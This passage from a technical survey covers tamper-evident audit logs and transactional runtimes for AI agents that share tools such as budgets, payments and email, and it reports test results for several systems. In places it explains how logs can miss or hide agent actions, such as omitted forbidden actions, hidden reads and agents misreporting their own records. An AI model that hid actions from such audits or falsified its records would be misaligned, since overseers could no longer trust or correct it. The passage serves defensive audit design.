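Hash chains, signatures and outside copies address a different problem, that of someone changing the log later. *Agent Flight Recorder* combines a hash chain with two further layers. In the chain, each record contains a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the one before. After every 100 records, the recorder combines their hashes into a Merkle tree, whose root is a single hash that depends on all of them. It then joins this root, *M*_t, to the result for the previous batch:

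*R*_t = *H*(*M*_t ‖ *R*_(t−1)),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Finally, it publishes *R*_t on a public blockchain, a step called anchoring.

The paper tested these layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. The table shows the share of attacks each combination detected.

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchoring |
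|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different versions to different people | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the last record, because no later record contained its hash. It also couldn't detect two versions of the log, since each version was consistent by itself. An auditor can detect either problem only by comparing the log with something published elsewhere.

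The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per record, which is negligible compared with most tool calls. Anchoring 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one record per second, batches of 100 would leave up to the last 100 seconds of records open to rewriting by an intruder before the next anchor. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds and cost about $23 on the cheaper network. These costs are projections from measured network usage and assumed prices.

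The 100% for reordering refers to records that someone swapped after the recorder wrote them. When several calls finish at about the same time, the recorder passes them through a single writer and numbers them in the order they arrive. *Agent Flight Recorder* calls this "observation ordering" and lets the recorder tag calls that ran concurrently. If B's refusal reaches the writer before A's "ok", the chain lists B first and passes every integrity check, and anchoring then makes the wrong order permanent.

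A hash chain can still support some claims about real time. The recorder needs each record's hash to compute the next record, so the chain shows the order in which it wrote them. If an honest recorder writes one record before sending each call and another after receiving the reply, then, as with any outside log, a call whose reply is recorded before another call's request did finish before the other was sent. But *Agent Flight Recorder* puts the request and its effects in the same record, so it doesn't show the interval between a call's start and end.

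Signatures have similar limits. Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature proves someone with the key signed a record, but not that a person intended the particular action. An agent may choose that action many steps after the person approved a general goal.

None of these methods can show that a log is complete, and *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof. If an operator leaves a forbidden action out of the log, the signed entries and any published fingerprint of them are the same as if the action had never happened, so an auditor can't use them to rule it out. However, a single authentic entry can prove a violation if the auditor also has a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do.

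According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a second log kept outside the harness revealed all 28 omissions and inventions that the hash chain had missed in the test by Dai and colleagues.

### When participants misreport

A storage server that holds a complete copy of a value can give it to a reader and leave the read out of its log, and no auditor can tell. Cogo and Bessani therefore split each value into blocks, so that a reader needs blocks from several servers.

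Suppose there are five servers, one of which may be faulty, and a reader needs four blocks. An audit waits for only four servers, since the fifth may never answer. In the worst case, the faulty server hides the read and the audit misses one of the three honest servers that supplied a block, which leaves two honest records. The faulty server can invent only one record, so an auditor who requires two will report every real reader and never accuse an agent that didn't try to read.

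The auditor may still accuse an agent that started a read but received too few blocks to recover the value. Cogo and Bessani prove that this is unavoidable if reads take only one round trip to the servers. Longer reads, or a total order on all operations, can prevent it. But most tools that agents use probably keep complete copies on each server, so an auditor has to trust the vendor's record of reads.

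Agents that write their own records can misreport too. Hu and Toueg (2025), in *You can lie but not deny*, describe a process that writes a value, lets another process read it, and then erases it and denies having written it. A signature prevents the denial, but if writing and signing are separate steps, another process may read the value before the writer has signed it. Their "authenticated register" makes writing and signing one step, and does so without cryptographic signatures, provided fewer than a third of the processes misbehave.

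Processes that may behave in any way at all, including lying, are called Byzantine. Linearizability needs a new definition for them, because their records may not describe real operations. Cohen and Keidar (2021), in *Tame the Wild with Byzantine Linearizability*, define a history *H* as Byzantine linearizable if there is a linearizable history *H*′ such that

*H*′ restricted to correct processes = *H* restricted to correct processes.

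The records of correct processes must stay as they are, but we may remove, add or change the operations of Byzantine ones. For a register with a Byzantine writer, almost any history therefore passes the test, because we can insert a suitable write before any read.

The test is also much weaker for the budget. The original log fails the ordinary check if C reads 100 instead of 40. But if A may have lied, we can ignore the times in its record. C could have read 100 at 7.2, A could have reserved 60 at 7.4, and the tool could have refused B at 7.6, all between C's call at 7 and B's response at 8. The log is then Byzantine linearizable, so the auditor can no longer prove the tool was at fault.

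An auditor can still establish some facts. If we assume that the tool worked correctly and at most one agent misreported in the log where C read 40, an auditor who doesn't know which agent that was can consider each in turn.

| Agent that may have misreported | What the other records establish | What might have happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | B's refusal and C's reading of 40 | A took the 60 in several calls, or at different times |
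| B | A's "ok" and C's reading of 40 | B never asked for money, or reserved up to 40 after C's read |
| C | A's "ok" and B's refusal | C never read the budget, or reserved up to 40 |

A took at least 60 in all three cases, so the auditor can report this without knowing whom to trust. The auditor can't report that the tool refused B, because the only record of the refusal may be false. If A and B may both have misreported, C's reading shows that they took 60 between them, but not how much each took.

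## Can an agent runtime supply the missing instant?

A tool can change a balance and log the change in one step if the balance and the log are in the same database. An agent runtime, the software that carries a model's requests to tools and returns the replies, rarely has that much control over the tools. But it controls when a call is approved, sent and treated as final, so perhaps one of those events could serve as the call's linearization point.

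That works only if the effect happens at the chosen event. If it doesn't, an auditor needs to know what the log contains after a crash between the event and the effect, and what the runtime assumes about its tools.

### Approving actions through a log

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, designed a runtime in which no action can start until the agent's log contains its approval. Each agent has its own append-only log, which is itself linearizable, and several programs take turns to read it and add to it:

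1. The driver asks the model for the next action and appends it as an intention.
2. Voters check the intention, using fixed rules or another model, and append their votes.
3. The decider counts the votes and appends a commit or an abort.
4. The executor reads the commit, carries out the action and appends the result.

The order of entries in the log resolves conflicts between these programs. Suppose a new driver replaces one that seems to have crashed, and the new driver's takeover notice is logged at position 9. If the old driver's last intention is then logged at position 10, every program ignores that intention.

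The commit entry is therefore a natural linearization point for the decision to act. The action happens later, between the commit and the result. If the executor crashes in between, the log contains a commit with no result, and the action may have happened fully, partly or not at all. The restarted executor doesn't repeat the action. The model proposes steps to inspect the environment and repair any damage, and the voters check those steps too. Normally, each log has at most one intention in progress, so a crash should leave only one uncertain action per agent.

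That one action can be large, because an intention may be a whole program. In the recovery test, a script had to compute a checksum for each of 2,000 folders. The researchers repeated the task until one run, the eighth, exceeded a three-minute limit, then gave that run's logged intentions to a recovery agent. The agent counted the lines in the script's output file and found that 1,184 folders were done. It replaced a slow way of listing files and finished the other 816 in 0.36 seconds. Recovery was easy because the output file had a line for each finished folder, whereas a script that sent 2,000 emails might leave no such record.

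LogAct also assumes that only one agent changes the environment, and leaves coordination between agents to future work. If A and B share a budget, each still has its own log, and positions in one log can't be compared with positions in the other. Voters can't solve this by looking at the balance, because it may change before the executor acts, so the action itself has to include the check.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* describes an architecture, Agentic Redux, that avoids separate logs. In its example, agent A may spend $45,000 and agent B $60,000 from a shared budget of $100,000. If each agent considers only its own state, both may spend, and the total exceeds the budget. In Agentic Redux, the agents send proposals to a meta-agent, which checks each one against fixed rules and rejects whichever it handles second. The linearization point is the meta-agent's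 decision, since nothing else can change the shared state.

The paper proves that the state never breaks the declared rules, even if agents make malicious proposals. But this state is the runtime's own record, and the paper leaves it to other software to record outside events faithfully. An approval for $45,000 therefore doesn't show that the bank has paid. If the program making the transfer crashes after the approval, the decision log is the same whether or not the money left.

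*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime from Amazon that has the same gap. One program writes each agent's log and saves the record that authorises an action before the action starts. But an effect and the record of its result "remain two operations", so after a crash the service may have to reconcile the call, or the runtime may have to retry it safely.

When L3M restarts after a crash, it closes any open call as it would after an interruption. An auditor checking linearizability should still treat the call as pending, because the closing entry is not a response.

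L3M can also rewind an agent to an earlier turn and restore the files the agent changed, but it cannot undo web requests already sent. The abandoned turns are removed from the model's context but stay in the log, so an auditor needs the log as well as the conversation.

### One switch for the data and its record

One design for an agent's memory explicitly names its linearization point. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, describe a memory table of fixed size that several processes can update. The table has a root, a small record that identifies its current contents and the matching audit log. An update goes as follows:

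1. A process reads the current root and prepares a new row, an audit record and a new root that refers to both.
2. It saves all of these in durable storage.
3. It replaces the old root with the new one in a single step, which succeeds only if the old root is still current.

The paper calls the third step the "commit linearization point". If another update has happened first, the step fails, and the attempt counts as having changed nothing. The effect and its record therefore happen at the same instant, much as they do in the budget tool that keeps its balance inside its log.

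The paper proves that any finite concurrent run is equivalent to making the successful updates one at a time, in the order they were published. The process checked each successful update against the exact table the update replaced, so repeating the updates in that order produces the same tables. After a crash, the system uses the newest root that passes its checks, so it recovers either the old table with the old audit log or the new table with the new one.

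Much of this result comes from the theorem's assumptions that each process checks its update against one consistent snapshot and that publication is serializable. Zou and Donz show what can go wrong without these assumptions. Two processes both find that a key is unused, and one writes it in row 7 while the other writes it in row 8. If the system compares only the row each process is replacing, both writes succeed and the table has two entries for the same key. Comparing the root of the whole table lets only one write succeed.

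Reads need a further condition, because the proof places each read after the publication of the root it used, even if that root was already out of date when the read began. In that case, the history would be serializable but not linearizable. The design's separate rule that only current rows may supply content has to exclude such reads.

The crash guarantee also assumes that storage never confirms a write too early and that the root changes atomically. The paper doesn't test any storage system. Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only rows in the table, so it can't supply an instant for a payment or a change in someone else's database.

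### Delaying effects until a commit

For tools outside its own storage, a runtime can delay an effect or try to reverse it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine the two. Their runtime groups calls that should succeed or fail together into a transaction:

1. Small adapters around the tools record which resources each call reads or changes.
2. Once all the calls have finished, the runtime seals the transaction, so nobody can add more calls to it.
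3. The runtime waits until all earlier transactions on the same resources have finished.
4. It then commits the transaction or aborts it.

To enforce the third step, the runtime gives each transaction *T* a number *e*(*T*) for its place in the order. Each resource *r* has a frontier, which reaches *e* only when every transaction numbered below *e* that touches *r* has finished. If *R*(*T*) is the set of resources that *T* read or changed, the transaction can commit only when

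frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*).

Suppose a transaction books a hotel and a flight and then emails a confirmation. The bookings go through immediately, because the runtime can cancel them later, but the adapter holds back the email. If the flight booking fails, the runtime cancels the hotel booking and discards the email.

Among transactions that use Atomix, the commit can serve as the linearization point. A later transaction on the same booking can't commit until the earlier one has finished, and it aborts if something it read has changed. For the hotel, though, the booking takes effect when the request arrives. If the transaction then aborts, it counts as never having happened, but the hotel may have turned away another guest before the booking was cancelled. The auditor needs the time of each call as well as the time of the commit.

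Mohammadi and colleagues compared several ways to prevent conflicts among four agents trying to cancel or modify the same order. Each agent paused to plan between reading and writing. Unprotected runs averaged 4.97 conflicting commits. Locks around single calls give each call its own instant, but they barely reduced the average, to 4.91. Atomix had no conflicting commits in 100 runs. Holding a lock for each agent's whole task also prevented conflicts, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average, whereas Atomix added no measurable wait.

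Atomix was also tested on customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, with faults injected into tool calls. At the highest setting, each call had a 0.30 probability of a fault, such as the tool acting but failing to reply, or receiving the same request twice. Using GPT-4.1, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leftover or duplicated effects. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying from it completed 16 of 30 (53%), and six other methods completed at most 7%. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer Atomix to checkpoints.

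All of this depends on the adapters detecting every call, listing every resource it touches and classifying its effects correctly. Tests with adapters deliberately set to list too few resources produced 66 violations in 200 trials. The prototype also runs in a single process, and only unit tests cover its protection against duplicates after a crash.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers crashes more fully. Its runtime puts an agent's file changes in a private copy of the workspace and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. Before committing, it writes a manifest of all these changes and actions. It then moves the files into the real workspace and, separately, releases the outside actions. If it crashes, its recovery depends on how far it had got through these steps.

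| State at the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record that a command ran | aborts |
| Commands running, with some results recorded | asks for a manual review |
| Validation in progress | validates again |
| Manifest written, commit unfinished | finishes if the files still match the manifest, otherwise rolls back |
| Outside action waiting in the outbox | leaves it waiting |
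| Outside action already sent | doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

If a task edits files and sends a message, there is no single instant at which both happen. A crash can leave the edited files in place and the message still in the outbox. The log at least shows this, because the outbox records each action's state. Manual review is necessary because the runtime can't prove how far a command got before the crash.

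Across 15 trials with five scripted failures, Cordon's local rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no stray changes and let the task resume every time. Restoring files with Git left a median of 73 differences, and the task couldn't resume in any of those 15 trials. But the trials covered only files and settings that the runtime could restore. Cordon blocks tools whose effects it can't observe, or records that they crossed its boundary.

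### An order fixed before the agents start

CoAgent, the runtime that Lyu and colleagues built, lets agents act immediately and repairs conflicts afterwards. Its protocol is called Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order, or MTPO:

1. **Launch.** The runtime gives each agent a rank. The finished run should match running the agents one at a time in rank order.
2. **Filtered reads.** When an agent reads an object, the runtime hides writes by agents with later ranks. It may use a saved copy or an earlier recorded reading. If neither is possible, it temporarily undoes the later-ranked writes.
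3. **Immediate writes.** Each write changes the live system at once, and the runtime records it under its agent's rank.
4. **Late writes.** Sometimes a write arrives after a later-ranked agent has already changed the same object. If the later-ranked agent replaced the whole value, the runtime records the late write without applying it, since the replacement would have erased it anyway. Otherwise, the runtime undoes the later-ranked changes and applies the late write. It then reapplies the undone changes or, on live systems it can't copy, notifies their agents, which decide whether to retry.
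5. **Notifications.** If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the runtime sends the later-ranked agent the new value. That agent's model decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work.
6. **Finish.** The run is complete when no agent has anything left to write and no notification is outstanding.

The ranks are necessary because notifications alone might never stop. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8. Agent 1 has to set *x* to half of *y*, and agent 2 has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each responded to every change by the other, they would keep halving forever. If agent 1 ranks first, it sets *x* to 4 and gets no notifications from agent 2. Agent 2 may at first set *y* to 4, but once notified of the change to *x*, it corrects *y* to 2 and stops. Running agent 1 and then agent 2 gives the same result.

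Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that this works in general. They replace the real run with an imaginary one in which each write happens once, at its agent's rank, and each read returns its final correct value from the start. Every dependency then points from an earlier rank to a later one, so the precedence graph has no cycle.

The paper's model assumes that the runtime puts all calls in one physical order and that each call takes effect atomically. The proof therefore assumes the instant that an auditor would like the runtime to supply. MTPO doesn't fix the problem of a tool that replies before it makes its change.

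Tools must also declare everything they read and write. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult because one Kubernetes command can set off changes beyond the objects it names. CoAgent has a separate agent build the tools, declare what they touch and write a script to reverse each change. In a test on 71 tasks, it found a working reversal for all 12 tools that made changes. But if a declaration omits an object, other agents won't get notifications about it. And a script that restores an old setting could erase a change that someone made outside the runtime in the meantime.

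The last major assumption is that agents respond to notifications correctly. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent wrongly judged whether a notification affected its task. The serial result is therefore only as reliable as the model's judgement, even if the rest of the runtime works perfectly.

Those trials used ten pairs of tasks, five in a simulated office and five on a live Kubernetes cluster. The second task in each pair conflicted with the first by design. Each method ran ten times per pair, and a trial counted as correct if its final state either met conditions that both serial orders satisfy or matched the result of one of those orders. The table compares each method's speed with that of running the agents one after the other.

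| Method | Speed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | only 13% of trials correct |
| Locks held until an agent finishes | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control: start again after a conflict | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 5% of trials with a misjudged notification |

Locking was slow because agents read widely at the start and then blocked each other when they tried to write. Optimistic control used 83% more tokens than serial execution, since each restart discarded finished work, while CoAgent used 15% more. Because the researchers built every pair to conflict, these results don't show how much CoAgent would help in ordinary use. They also concern only final states, whereas an auditor may need to know the intermediate steps.

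### The serial account and the physical record

In this invented run of MTPO, A ranks before B, and the budget starts at 100.

| Time | Event | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B reserves 70 and gets "ok" | 30 |
| 2 | a dashboard outside the runtime reads 30 | 30 |
| 3 | A calls `reserve(60)`, and the runtime undoes B's reservation | 100 |
| 4 | A's reservation takes effect, and A gets "ok" | 40 |
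| 5 | B, after a notification, tries again and gets "refused" | 40 |

In the serial account, A reserves 60 and the tool then refuses B. The balance goes from 100 to 40 and is never 30. This account gives the right final balance and explains why B has no money. But an auditor who used it as a record of events would conclude that the dashboard, which showed 30, had malfunctioned. Someone may also have cancelled another purchase because of that low figure.

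The serial account also fails as a linearization of the calls. B's first call finished before A's call began, so a linearization must put B's first call before A's. If the log contains only the two successful reservations, no order is valid, because together they take 130 from a budget of 100. If the log also includes the undo as an operation, the order in which the events happened is valid: B reserves 70, the dashboard reads 30, the runtime returns 70, A reserves 60, and the tool refuses B.

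The serial account also changes reads. MTPO treats an agent that read an old value and then repaired its work as if it had read the new value originally. When the researchers replayed the canary case, the canary kept the bad image for 6.4 seconds after A's repair, but in the serial account B never reads the bad image. If the canary had been serving traffic, its users might have hit a fault that the serial account omits.

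An audit log therefore has to record every write, when it took effect and, if the runtime undid it, when that happened. It must also record the agents' ranks, the notifications and what each agent did in response. The ranks explain why the runtime reversed B's reservation, and the times show what anyone else could have seen before the reversal.

A runtime may not keep its records long enough for an audit. CoAgent saves the data needed to undo a change, but deletes it when the agent commits. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) likewise describes a data agent that drops failed attempts from its memory. Dropping them may stop an agent from building on bad results, but an auditor still needs those attempts.

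### Payments and email

Nobody can undo an email that someone has read, and a refund doesn't erase the original payment. CoAgent therefore refuses an irreversible call until every agent with an earlier rank has committed, then tells the waiting agent it can proceed. Atomix accepts the call but holds it and returns "queued" to the agent.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested what happens when a transaction that includes an email has to abort. They ran 500 trials of each method in which the email should not have gone out.

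| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 100% |
| Reverse completed steps afterwards | 80% |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 40% |
| Atomix | 0% |
| Atomix, with the email tool misclassified | 60% |

Two other methods that held emails back also sent none. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a separate set of trials where sending was correct. The zero for Atomix excludes any emails that the provider sent before the adapter recorded the call. The researchers logged those emails separately.

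Holding an action ensures that the decision comes before the effect, but the two remain separate steps. If the runtime releases a payment and crashes before getting a reply, its log can't show whether the money moved, and a retry may pay twice unless the payment service supports idempotency keys.

A transaction with several irreversible actions creates another problem, because the runtime has to release them one after another. If it pays one supplier and the payment to a second keeps failing, it can't take back the first. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no runtime can prevent this from outside the tools. The payment services would have to support a joint commit. Atomix can only stop and record which actions went through.

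Delaying an action also delays its result. An agent that receives "queued" in response to a payment request has no payment reference and doesn't know whether the bank will accept the payment. If its next step depends on either, it has to commit the payment first and continue in a new transaction. The first transaction is then final even if the second fails.

For each irreversible action, the log should therefore record when the agent asked for it, when the runtime released it and when the provider confirmed it. The auditor should place the effect between the release and the confirmation, not at the agent's original request. If the confirmation is missing, the auditor has to treat the action as pending and ask the provider whether it happened.
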